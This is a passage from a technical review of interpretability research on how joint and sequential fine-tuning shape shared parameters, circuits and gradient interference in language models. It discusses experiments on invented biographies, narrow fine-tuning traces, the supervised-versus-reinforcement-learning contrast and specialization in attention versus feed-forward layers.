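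The timing of learning also seems to matter. An easy general task can produce a useful representation before the model has learned to solve the target task. If two tasks are equally hard, the model may make no progress on either, even if they could share a solution. Training on maximum and median before addition succeeded, which supports this explanation, because the model already had the ordered embedding when it started learning addition.

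Task relatedness does not explain all the differences between these studies. In the experiments that found the clearest separation, one input required several answers at once. The experiments with inserted circuits, nested operations and longer problems required one operation at a time, and they found more evidence of sharing or transfer. Their design is closer to ordinary multi-task fine-tuning, since language models usually receive one request at a time. The studies also used different measures, so separating these influences would require a comparison that changes only the output format. For example, researchers could train the same model on addition and subtraction twice, once with an operator symbol indicating which answer to give and once with both answers required for every pair of numbers, and ablate the same kinds of components in each.

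Model size may limit how far these results apply to pretrained language models. Training on easy operations as well made the most difference in models too small to learn addition alone. Pretrained language models rarely have so little capacity, which removes one reason to share components. But they start with many useful representations, and adapting one of those may be easier than building a separate circuit.

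## Joint fine-tuning of pretrained language models

Zhang and colleagues' experiment using invented people is the closest test of what joint fine-tuning does to pretrained language models. It compares joint with sequential fine-tuning and mostly examines weights and activations rather than circuits, so it provides indirect evidence about how a general task affects a target task's circuit.

### Facts about invented people

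The data describe 10,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type. Each person has one six-sentence biography (the general task), with one sentence per attribute, always in that order. The models trained on questions (the target task) about only 5,000 of the people and were tested on questions about the other 5,000.

The table compares joint training with two-stage training, in which the model was trained on all the biographies before the questions. It gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

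| Model | Training | Completing biographies | Questions about trained people | Questions about the other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Biographies only | 98.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | Two-stage | 97.2 | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| | Joint | 97.4 | 98.4 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Biographies only | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Two-stage | 88.7 | 98.4 | 10.5 |
| | Joint | 96.7 | 98.1 | 48.9 |

Both schedules taught the models to answer questions, but only joint training let them use most of the stored facts to answer new ones. Forgetting explains little of the gap. Llama's two-stage model could still complete 97% of the biographies, and Pythia's lost 11 points in its second stage, far less than the 38-point gap between it and the joint model. A later version of the paper adds Qwen3-4B, which shows the same pattern.

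For Llama, two-stage training used slightly fewer examples than joint training, about 321,000 versus 338,000 (updates multiplied by batch size). But two-stage training took 7,220 updates, of which only 400 were on questions, while joint training took 10,571 updates on mixed batches. A second stage with smaller batches and more updates would show whether the difference in updates matters.

### The cross-task gradient trace

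Zhang and colleagues looked for weights that both tasks had influenced during training. For each weight *i*, their cross-task gradient trace adds up the gradients from one task's examples:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{task}} = \sum_{d_n \in D_{\text{task}}} \mathrm{lr}(d_n)\, \mathrm{grad}_i(d_n) .$$

Here $\mathrm{grad}_i(d_n)$ is the slope of the loss on example $d_n$ with respect to the weight, and $\mathrm{lr}(d_n)$ is the learning rate when the model trained on that example. The *k* weights with the highest traces form the set $A_{\text{task}}$. The shared parameters are those in both sets,

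$$S = A_{\text{biographies}} \cap A_{\text{questions}} ,$$

with *k* set to 100 million. The models never trained on questions about the held-out people, so for them the researchers combined the trace from their biographies with the trace from questions about the other people.

The trace only approximates how far each task moved a weight. It would equal the actual change (apart from its sign) under plain gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. A weight with small, steady gradients can therefore move far while its trace stays low. They also estimated the traces from only 20 people to save computation.

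Some weights will be in both sets by chance. If each set contains 100 million of roughly three billion weights, two random sets would share about three million. Sets traced from unrelated tasks probably share more, because some layers may receive large gradients whatever the task. Tracing an unrelated task in the same mixture would therefore give a better baseline.

### Resetting the shared parameters

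The jointly trained Llama had about 1.2 times as many shared parameters as the two-stage model. When Zhang and colleagues reset these shared parameters to their pretrained values, accuracy on the held-out people fell from 74.7% to 8.7% in the joint model, but only from 35.9% to 29.2% in the two-stage model.

The two-stage model started from a much lower accuracy than the joint model, so it could not have lost the 66 points that the joint model did. However, the joint model also lost much more as a share of its starting accuracy, 88% compared with 19% for the two-stage model.

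Zhang and colleagues include a control that resets randomly chosen parameters, to test whether resetting any set of this size would do similar damage. This control is weak because a random set contains few of the weights with large gradients. A stronger control would reset the same number of weights, chosen for high traces on biographies alone or on questions alone. If that did as much damage, the effect would come from how strongly the weights were updated, not from their being shared between biographies and questions.

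Comparing the two schedules on questions about people seen in training would be fairer. Both models answer at least 98% of these questions correctly, so their accuracy would be almost the same before the shared parameters are reset.

### Grafting

Grafting looks for a small set of fine-tuned weights that is enough for the task. It combines the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ as

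$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}} ,$$

where the mask $\gamma$ is 1 for every weight that keeps its fine-tuned value and 0 for every other, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Zhang and colleagues optimized the mask to find the smallest set that recovered 92–97% of the fine-tuned model's performance. In the jointly trained Llama, 5.08 million weights were enough, less than 0.2% of the model. About 0.47 million of them were shared parameters, compared with 0.38 million in the two-stage model's graft.

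Removing the shared parameters had almost the same effect in both grafts. The recovery rate, the share of the full model's accuracy that the graft reproduces, fell to 15.7% in the graft from joint training and 15.1% in the graft from two-stage training. This weakens the claim that shared parameters matter only after joint training.

In the later version's account of the same comparison, the shared parameters contributed 58.2 points of accuracy in the joint model and 27.6 in the two-stage model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shared parameters are more effective per parameter after joint training. But most of that difference comes from the joint model's higher accuracy. The contributions are 78% of the full joint model's accuracy and 77% of the full two-stage model's.

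Resetting the shared parameters of the two-stage model did little damage in the full model but much more in the graft, which is puzzling. One possible explanation is that other fine-tuned weights in the full model duplicate what the shared ones do. The graft would lack these duplicates because a search for the smallest sufficient set leaves them out. If so, both schedules produce shared parameters that support recall, but joint training makes the model depend on them more because fewer other weights duplicate their function.

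### From weights to heads and neurons

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the shared parameters lie in the components that recall depends on. They divided each attention head into its query, key, value and output matrices, ranked these parts by how many shared parameters each contained, and intervened on them in the grafted models.

In Pythia, the top 10% of these head parts contained over 60% of the attention layers' shared parameters, and ablating them lowered performance by more than 90%. Keeping the top 80% preserved over 80% of performance, compared with less than 70% when the researchers ranked the parts by total grafted parameters. A random ranking preserved the least. Ranking by shared parameters also worked best in Llama.

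The ablation result is more informative than the concentration of shared parameters, because any ranking by shared parameters puts a disproportionately large share of them at the top. The ablation links these parameters to particular components that the answers depend on.

The results for the feed-forward layers were more mixed. Ablating the 320 neurons with the most shared parameters, out of over 200,000 in Llama, lowered performance by more than 60%. But recovering the graft's full performance required almost all the neurons, including many with no shared parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers store the facts across many neurons, while a few critical ones enable recall.

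These results don't establish component reuse. Both tasks could strongly update the same head even if it performs a different function in each. The neuron experiments measured performance only on questions. To show reuse, researchers would have to ablate the same components while the model completes biographies and check that they perform the same function there.

Head 17 in layer 21 of Llama comes closer to showing reuse. Its output matrix ranks second in number of shared parameters in the joint model and 17th in the two-stage model. In an example about one person's university, the joint model's head attended to the person and the relevant relation in both the biography and the question, and its output favoured the same token in both. In the two-stage model, the head's attention was more diffuse, and its output favoured different tokens. This pattern is consistent with reuse, but the evidence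 covers only one head and one person, without an ablation on both tasks.

### Why joint training makes stored facts easier to recall

Results for individual attributes suggest what goes wrong in two-stage training. The table lists the attributes in the order they appear in the biographies, with percent accuracy on questions about the held-out people.

| Attribute | Llama, two-stage | Llama, joint | Pythia, two-stage | Pythia, joint |
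|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 | 9.2 | 57.3 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 | 61.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 | 7.5 | 58.3 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 | 6.6 | 57.0 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 | 3.1 | 35.2 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 | 19.7 | 24.2 |

The two-stage Llama model recalls the birth date nearly as well as the joint model but does much worse on later attributes. Blood type is an exception, perhaps because it has only eight possible values.

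When a model learns to predict a job from a biography, it can use the birth date, city and university in the preceding sentences as well as the name. A question gives only the name and the type of attribute requested, so a model that has tied the job to all of the preceding text may fail to recall it. Joint training discourages this because the model also trains on questions about half of the people while it is still learning the biographies, and its loss is higher when it can't answer them.

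Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to predict the job from the model's final activations on different parts of the biography. With only the name and the start of the job sentence, the classifier for the joint model reached 81.6% of its accuracy with the full preceding text. For the two-stage model, the figure was only 47.8%.

In a conference paper from March 2026, Zhang and colleagues separated two possible causes of failed recall. The model might represent a fact differently in biographies and questions, or it might read the answer from that representation differently. They trained one linear probe on activations from biographies and another on activations from questions, then swapped either the activations or the probes:

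$$\Delta_{\text{rep}} = \left| \mathrm{Acc}(h_Q W_Q) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_B W_Q) \right| ,$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mech}} = \left| \mathrm{Acc}(h_Q W_B) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_Q W_Q) \right| .$$

Here *h* is an activation, *W* is a probe, and the subscripts stand for questions and biographies. A large $\Delta_{\text{rep}}$ means the representations differ, and a large $\Delta_{\text{mech}}$ means the readouts differ.

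On questions about jobs, the two-stage Llama had a much larger $\Delta_{\text{rep}}$ than the joint model, while $\Delta_{\text{mech}}$ was fairly small in both. When the researchers replaced the full biography with a single sentence about the person's job, $\Delta_{\text{rep}}$ fell below 10 points and $\Delta_{\text{mech}}$ was close to zero in both models. The long text before the fact was therefore the main problem, not the difference between a statement and a question.

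If the probes reflect what the model does, the last step of recall was similar under both schedules, and joint training mostly changed the earlier steps. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The explanation also fits Pythia poorly. The birth date comes before all other attributes, yet Pythia's two-stage model recalled only 9.2% of birth dates.

Shuffling the sentences in the biographies would test whether this benefit requires joint training, because the model could no longer rely on the same attributes always coming first. If two-stage training then closed most of the gap, varied biographies would be a substitute for joint training.

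### Gradients and matching representations

The paper's later version proposes that joint training aligns the gradients from biographies and questions, that the aligned gradients produce matching representations, and that these representations make recall possible.

Zhang and colleagues measured the match as the cosine similarity between a person's two activations. For the job attribute, this similarity exceeded the successful-recall threshold for 76% of people in the joint Llama model and 20% in the two-stage model. The gradients for correctly recalled facts were also more similar in the joint model than in the two-stage model. Their similarity was about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout joint training but stayed below 0.7 during the second stage of two-stage training.

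Part of the link between matching representations and recall comes from the method. The researchers measured similarity only within selected directions of the activations, and chose those directions partly so that differences would be large when recall failed and small when it succeeded.

It is also unclear whether matching gradients cause matching representations or result from them. The gradient at an activation depends on the activation and the right answer, so if a biography and a question already produce similar activations and have the same answer, their gradients will be similar too. Researchers could help settle this by adding a term to the two-stage loss that forces the gradients to match and seeing whether recall improves.

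### How a recall circuit forms

Zhang and colleagues started from pretrained models that could already recall facts about real people, so joint training did not have to create a recall mechanism. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how such a mechanism forms by training small transformers from scratch on similar biographies. The models first learned which attribute values were common. Their performance then stalled for a long time before they learned facts about individuals.

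The researchers trained one model, saved its attention patterns at several points, and trained a second model from scratch with those patterns in place of its own. Patterns saved after the stall eliminated the stall in the second model. During the stall, the first model also began to attend more to a person's name when predicting an attribute. These results are good evidence that attention circuits for recall formed while accuracy was flat.

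A single circuit can recall thousands of facts, which makes fact storage a plausible general task. But Zucchet and colleagues did not train the models to answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a target task would reuse the circuit.

### General text in narrow fine-tuning

Joint training can change a model even when the added data have nothing to do with the target task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations:

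$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left( h_j^{\text{ft}} - h_j^{\text{base}} \right) ,$$

where *j* is one of the first five token positions and *h* is the residual stream at the middle layer.

The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added them to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its fine-tuning data. Another language model, given these results and five exchanges with each pair of models, identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges.

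Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always acting as if the text were about cakes. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned activation along the direction $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\, h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\, \bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2} .$$

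This intervention made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The result for Gemma on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect.

They then mixed general web text into the training data of models fine-tuned on false facts. They kept the number of fine-tuning documents at 40,000 and varied the amount of web text from a tenth of that number to twice that number. Adding a tenth as much web text substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts, the language model could no longer reliably identify the subject, and with twice as much web text, steering with the difference had almost no specific effect.

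In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared when the smallest amount of web text tested was mixed in, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other models showed a milder trade-off. By contrast, the biographies added in the experiment on invented people contained the information that the questions required.

### What activation differences show about circuits

Comparing activations between the base and fine-tuned models can show that fine-tuning changed what the model computes, and replacing one model's activations with the other's can show that the change affects predictions. These tests do not identify the circuit responsible, because the same difference could come from one feed-forward layer or from small changes in dozens of heads. Patching each component's output separately from one model into the other could distinguish these cases.

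Averaging also hides changes that depend on the input. Suppose fine-tuning makes a head copy the first name in some prompts and the second in others. The head now behaves very differently, but its average output may be the same. A circuit for indirect object identification could also change completely without affecting what the model computes on the first five tokens of random web pages, because the task rarely comes up there. So weaker traces after mixing are not evidence that the target circuit stayed closer to the original.

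Zero ablation can also lead to the reverse mistake, because it is sensitive to constant shifts in a head's output. Narrow fine-tuning produces strong constant shifts and mixed training produces weaker ones, so zero ablation could make it look as if joint training changed a circuit when it only weakened a shift.

Minder's results suggest another control for the experiment on invented people. Two-stage training ended with 400 updates on questions alone. This narrow fine-tuning might have shifted the model's activations in ways that joint training avoided. Adding unrelated text to the second stage would show how much of joint training's advantage comes from more varied data.

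### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared a target task's circuit across all four models (base, target-only, general-only and joint). The table lists the closest studies. Its entries for earlier studies refer to the experiments on entity tracking, arithmetic with LoRA, and indirect object identification (IOI) with children's stories.

| Study | Models available | Missing model or models | What it compared |
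|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Base, general-only, joint | Target-only | Weights, activations and some components |
| Minder and colleagues | Base, target-only, joint | General-only | Activations |
| Entity tracking | Base, general-only | Target-only, joint | Circuits |
| Arithmetic with LoRA | Base, target-only | General-only, joint | Circuits |
| IOI with stories | Base, target-only, joint | General-only | Circuits |

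The IOI experiment is the nearest at the level of circuits, although its joint model also received far more updates than its target-only model.

The experiment on invented people has a more basic problem, because a model trained only on questions could not know anything about the held-out people. It would score near 2.8%, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In this experiment, the general task supplies the facts as well as a way to store them. Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing circuits on the people included in question training, because a model trained only on questions can learn those people's attributes.

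Two older studies compared single-task with joint training in encoders, which produce representations for labelling text instead of predicting the next word. *The Stem Cell Hypothesis* (2021) found that its jointly trained model used almost the same attention heads as its single-task models. This suggests that joint training mostly kept the heads that each task would have used anyway. However, the study did not designate one task as general and measure the effect of adding it, and the same heads may have done different work in each model.

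*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* trained BERT models on nine language tasks together. The larger model scored 60.5% on judging whether sentences are grammatical after single-task training and 56.8% after joint training. Training only the most important heads in the last part of joint training raised the latter score to 60.0%. No task served as the general one, so the study shows that training on the whole mixture lowered the score but does not attribute the drop to any particular task.

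The contrast is clearer in small arithmetic transformers, but these were not pretrained. In a study by Both and colleagues, a model trained only on addition attended mainly to brackets and other structural symbols, while a jointly trained one attended to the digits it was combining.

A full comparison would also need a measure of circuit overlap that is below its maximum before joint training. Li and Subramani report that in the Gemma 2 models, one method finds identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic when it treats each feed-forward layer as a single component. Joint training could not increase this overlap, even if it made the two tasks share more inside those layers.

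Finer measures leave more room to detect differences between circuits, but they also vary more. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits for different versions of the same task shared an average of only 30–66% of their most important connections, depending on the task, the model and how the versions differed. A 50% overlap between the circuits of a target-only model and a joint model could therefore reflect a change in the prompts as easily as an effect of the general task.

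## When tasks compete for the same parameters

Joint training can also hurt a task. In the small arithmetic transformers, one mixture of three operations needed a larger model than any of the three did alone. If two tasks use the same parameters but need different values for them, every update is a compromise. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance interference. They mostly study it by comparing gradients, which they can do without finding a circuit, so the evidence is mainly about parameters during training, not the components a finished model uses.

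### Conflicting gradients

Suppose a model trains on a general task *G* and a target task *T*, whose losses count with weights $w_G$ and $w_T$. The gradient of the joint loss is the weighted sum of the two tasks' gradients:

$$g = w_G\, g_G + w_T\, g_T .$$

Each training step changes the parameters by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A small step for *G* alone changes the loss on *T* by about

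$$\Delta L_T \approx -\eta\, g_G \cdot g_T = -\eta\, \lVert g_G \rVert\, \lVert g_T \rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, the step for *G* also lowers the loss on *T*. If it is negative, the step raises it.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, gradients $g_G = (3, 1)$ and $g_T = (-2, 2)$, and a learning rate of 0.01. The dot product $g_G \cdot g_T$ is −4, and the cosine similarity is −0.45.

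| Step | Gradient used | Change in loss on *G* | Change in loss on *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* only | (3, 1) | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| *T* only | (−2, 2) | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Both, equal weights | (1, 3) | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Both, *G* weighted three times as heavily | (7, 5) | −0.26 | +0.04 |

With equal weights, the joint step lowers both losses, though each falls by less than in a step for that task alone. A model can therefore learn both tasks together even when their gradients have a negative cosine. But if *G* has three times the weight, the loss on *T* rises. A general task can thus damage a target task when it dominates the mixture, even if a smaller amount of it would not.

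The two tasks conflict only on the first parameter. A cosine computed over a whole model can similarly hide a conflict in one component, so some researchers compute a separate cosine for each layer or block.

Two tasks can use the same parameters even when the cosine between their gradients is zero. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of zero, but a step along either one changes both parameters.

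### Parameters that many tasks use

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for parameters that many tasks use. They examined a Llama 3 model and a Qwen3 model with 3 and 4 billion parameters on 15 language tasks, such as sentiment analysis. They counted a neuron as active on a task if its average activation over the task's examples exceeded a small threshold. For individual parameters, they averaged the squared gradient,

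$$F_i = \text{average of } \left( \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial W_i} \right)^2 ,$$

which is large if small changes to the parameter $W_i$ strongly affect the probability of the right answer *y*. The main analysis covers one of the matrices in each feed-forward layer.

Only a small share of neurons and parameters were active on any given task, and most of those were also active on other tasks. Some were active on all 15. The researchers found similar sharing in models with eight small LoRA modules, called experts, of which each task used four. That result is less informative, because the average expert would be used by 7.5 of the 15 tasks even if the tasks were unrelated.

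Certain groups of neurons and parameters were consistently active together across tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a model has a small number of "basic abilities" and combines them to perform each task. They present this as an analogy and did not ablate the groups or identify what any of them does. Neurons active on all 15 tasks could be doing something that any text requires.

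Squaring the gradient also removes its sign, so this kind of map shows only where tasks could interfere. In the two-parameter example, both parameters have large squared gradients for both tasks, although the tasks conflict over only one of them.

Their method, BADIT, separates groups of parameters instead of separating tasks.

1. It splits each pretrained matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The strongest pieces form *K* LoRA experts, and the rest stay frozen:

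$$W_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k A_k B_k + \widehat{W} .$$

The scale factors $\alpha_k$ start at 1, so the model is initially unchanged.

2. During training, it regroups the pieces by the direction of their gradients. Pieces with similar gradients go into the same expert, while the gradients of different experts stay nearly perpendicular. Regrouping does not change the model's output.

The table's scores are better evidence about interference than the angle between experts' gradients, which stayed near 90° throughout training. That angle is measured between two experts on the same data, but interference depends on how two tasks' gradients compare on the same parameters. The scores are averages over six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They use ROUGE, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, from 0 to 100.

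| | Ordinary LoRA | BADIT |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| Sequential training | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Joint training compared with training on each task alone | −1.1 | +0.7 |

BADIT scores about 1.9 points higher than ordinary joint tuning. The paper's headline gain of 2.68 points is over another specialized method, and that figure matches the sequential results. With ordinary LoRA, switching from sequential to joint training adds 6.9 points, far more than separating the parameters does.

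If the last row is a plain difference in scores, both methods score about 54.0 when they train on each task alone. In that case, BADIT's advantage appears only when tasks train together, as would be expected if it reduces interference. In sequential training, BADIT took about 1.6 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA. Regrouping accounted for 1.0 to 1.3 points of the joint score in the three larger models.

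### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Interference also depends on the kind of training. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four kinds of problem. They compared supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for the LoRA runs.

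| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, joint | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, sequential | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement, joint | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement, sequential | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

The paper reports a 23.1% decline from sequential supervised training, calculated by averaging the relative change on each task. Average accuracy fell from 41.0% to 33.2%, and logic accounts for 70% of that fall. Logic was trained last, so forgetting in a later stage can't explain its decline. Supervised training on maths alone lowered logic accuracy to 15%, and training on science alone lowered it to 10%. Training the base model on logic alone reached 35%, but the final stage of sequential training evidently failed to reverse this kind of loss. The paper does not explain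 why.

Joint supervised training raised all four scores. In a larger set of experiments with full fine-tuning, joint training improved average accuracy by 5.2 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. Training a separate model for each task improved average accuracy by 5.5 and 3.8 points, respectively. These tasks therefore hardly interfered when the model learned them together, although they interfered severely when it learned them one after another.

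To find out why reinforcement learning avoided the problem, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the base model's parameters from those of each single-task model. The resulting updates had an average length of 7.4 for supervised training and about 0.03 for reinforcement learning. Supervised training changed 93% of parameters by more than 0.00001, compared with about 20% for reinforcement learning. The absolute cosine similarity between different tasks' updates was roughly 0.1 to 1 for supervised training and about 0.00001 for reinforcement learning.

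They attribute the difference in direction partly to how GRPO scores answers. The model writes *G* answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage $A_k$, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. The advantages sum to zero. If the gradient for answer *k* consists of a part $\mu$ common to all answers and a part $\epsilon_k$ of its own, the common part cancels:

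$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k (\mu + \epsilon_k) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k\, \epsilon_k .$$

For example, suppose a right answer has the gradient (5, 1) and a wrong one has (5, −1), with advantages of 1 and −1. GRPO weights each gradient by its advantage and averages them to get (0, 1), whereas supervised training on the right answer would use (5, 1). If every task's gradient has the same large first entry, supervised gradients for different tasks will look alike, but GRPO's will not because that entry cancels.

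But by this argument, the cosines between supervised gradients should be *positive*, meaning that a small step for one task helps the other. In the paper's theory, a large product of two gradients counts as interference whatever its sign. The theory's upper limit on that product allows more interference in supervised training but doesn't show that any occurs. The updates for maths and code did point in opposite directions, yet supervised training on code lowered maths scores by only 2.4 points, less than training on science (7.4) or logic (3.6).

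Perpendicular updates don't explain everything about reinforcement learning either. Training on maths raised science from 34.9% to 42.5%, so the tasks were not independent.

The size of the updates may matter more than their direction. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes smaller updates as the advantages shrink, while supervised training keeps making updates of similar size. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the supervised runs also had a learning rate more than three times as high and mostly used different training data. A supervised run with updates as small as those in reinforcement learning would help separate the effect of size from that of direction.

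The researchers also trained a separate model on each task and added the updates together. With reinforcement learning, the combined 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 94% of the single-task models' performance, compared with 65% for supervised training. Removing one task's reinforcement-learning update from the combined model lowered the score on that task by an average of 7.1 points and left the other scores about the same. But some tasks did interfere with each other. When the updates for maths and for puzzles such as Sudoku were combined, performance fell by 4% on maths and 6% on the puzzles compared with the single-task models.

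### Attention or feed-forward layers

If attention mostly moves information between tokens and feed-forward layers mostly store and transform it, many tasks might share attention while needing different feed-forward computations. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FlexUMM*, report an experiment that seems to support this. They were designing models that both answer questions about images and generate images, but the experiment uses small transformers and two artificial tasks. At each layer $\ell$, the tasks have a common loss and a private one:

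$$L^A_\ell = L^{\text{shared}}_\ell + \lambda_\ell L^{A,\text{private}}_\ell , \qquad L^B_\ell = L^{\text{shared}}_\ell + \lambda_\ell L^{B,\text{private}}_\ell .$$

The private targets oppose each other, and the researchers gave them a weight $\lambda_\ell$ that grows with depth. In the main eight-layer model, the cosine between the two tasks' attention gradients was 1.000 in every layer, while the cosine between their feed-forward gradients fell from 0.955 to −0.758.

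The design largely determines this fall. Let *s* be the gradient of the shared loss and *p* the gradient of task A's private loss. If task B's private gradient is $-p$, the tasks' full gradients are $s + \lambda p$ and $s - \lambda p$. If *s* and *p* are also perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1 - \lambda^2}{1 + \lambda^2} .$$

This formula reproduces the measured values to within about 0.02.

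| Layer | Weight of the private loss | Cosine from the formula | Measured feed-forward cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 1.74 | −0.502 | −0.520 |
| 8 | 2.65 | −0.751 | −0.758 |

The feed-forward gradients thus diverge at almost exactly the rate the researchers built in. The attention cosine was 1.000 at the first and last layers in all nine combinations of model size and private loss, which suggests that the private losses barely affected attention. Luo and colleagues call the result a design hypothesis and say it does not show what happens in a real model.

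They also tested the idea on Bagel, a 14-billion-parameter model. Adding specialized modules to its feed-forward layers raised its score on MMStar, a test of questions about images, from 63.2 to 70.8. Adding them to attention gave 62.3, and adding them to both gave 68.9. On a test of image generation, specialized attention did almost as well as specialized feed-forward layers (81.2 and 82.0, up from 78.8). This is some evidence that extra capacity is more useful in feed-forward layers than in attention, at least for answering questions, but these scores don't measure how much the tasks shared attention in the original model.

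An earlier experiment, posted to an online forum, provides more direct evidence. Its author tried to remove the ability to write code from Meta's OPT and Galactica models while preserving their ability to write other text, and also tried the reverse, measuring how well the models predicted the next token. The author compared how often each feed-forward neuron was active on code and on general text, deleted the neurons with the most lopsided ratios, and repeated the process. Random deletion served as the baseline.

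A separation score measured how far one ability could decline without the other, from 0% for two abilities that decline together to 100% for complete separation. Code and general text scored about 65–75% in larger models and 45–65% in smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from other code, scoring 20–35% in larger models and 0–20% in smaller ones. Deleting feed-forward neurons generally separated the abilities better than deleting parts of attention. Early attention layers looked more general than later ones.

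The author tentatively concluded that attention is more general and feed-forward layers are more task-specific. However, attention may have looked more general because the author had no equally good way to choose which parts of it to delete. The attention scores used the size or spread of its outputs and left out the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. The general text also included some code, so complete separation was impossible.

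### How layers can overlap while their neurons separate

The finding that feed-forward neurons are fairly task-specific is compatible with the very high overlap that Li and Subramani found between tasks' feed-forward layers. They counted whole layers, and two tasks can use the same layer while sharing few of its neurons.

A third measurement is gradient agreement, the cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients. Suppose each task uses 100 of a layer's neurons, with 10 in common, and its gradient has the same magnitude on every neuron it uses and is zero elsewhere. The cosine is then 0.1 if the two gradients point in the same direction on all the shared neurons, and −0.1 if they point in opposite directions on all of them. Tasks that mostly use separate neurons therefore have a cosine near zero, even though both circuits contain the layer.

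Two tasks can reach a cosine of −0.758 in a feed-forward layer only if they need to change many of the same parameters in opposite directions, so a strongly negative cosine is not evidence that they use separate neurons. The artificial tasks conflicted because they shared the layer, whereas in the forum experiment, code and text were partly separate. Conflict early in training might lead to separation later, but neither experiment followed a model through that process.

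The evidence is also mixed on whether tasks share attention more than feed-forward layers, so it is too early to generalize. Joint training on biographies and questions concentrated shared parameters in certain parts of attention heads, but Li and Subramani's coarse circuits overlapped mainly in their feed-forward layers. A fair comparison would need units of similar size, such as single neurons in both kinds of block, and the same ablation for each.

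### What gradients leave open about circuits

A gradient measures how the loss would change if the parameters moved slightly, not which components the model's answer currently depends on. Joint training can resolve a gradient conflict by finding a compromise within the same component, using different neurons for the two tasks, or using an earlier head to signal the current task to the component. All three can lower both losses, and a negative cosine between the tasks' gradients at the start of training doesn't show which will happen.

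Even the effect on performance is hard to predict from one comparison of the tasks' gradients. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on several domains in 16 controlled runs. The two tasks' gradients had a positive cosine in nine runs, but in some of these, the next update still substantially reduced performance on a task. The first-order formula assumes that the gradients stay the same during the step, but they may change as soon as the parameters move.

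Comparing gradients can also fail to detect reuse. Suppose both tasks depend on a Name Mover head that already copies the right name almost perfectly. Changing the head would barely improve performance on either task, so both gradients on its parameters are close to zero and their cosine similarity gives little information about reuse. Ablating the head would still hurt performance on both tasks.
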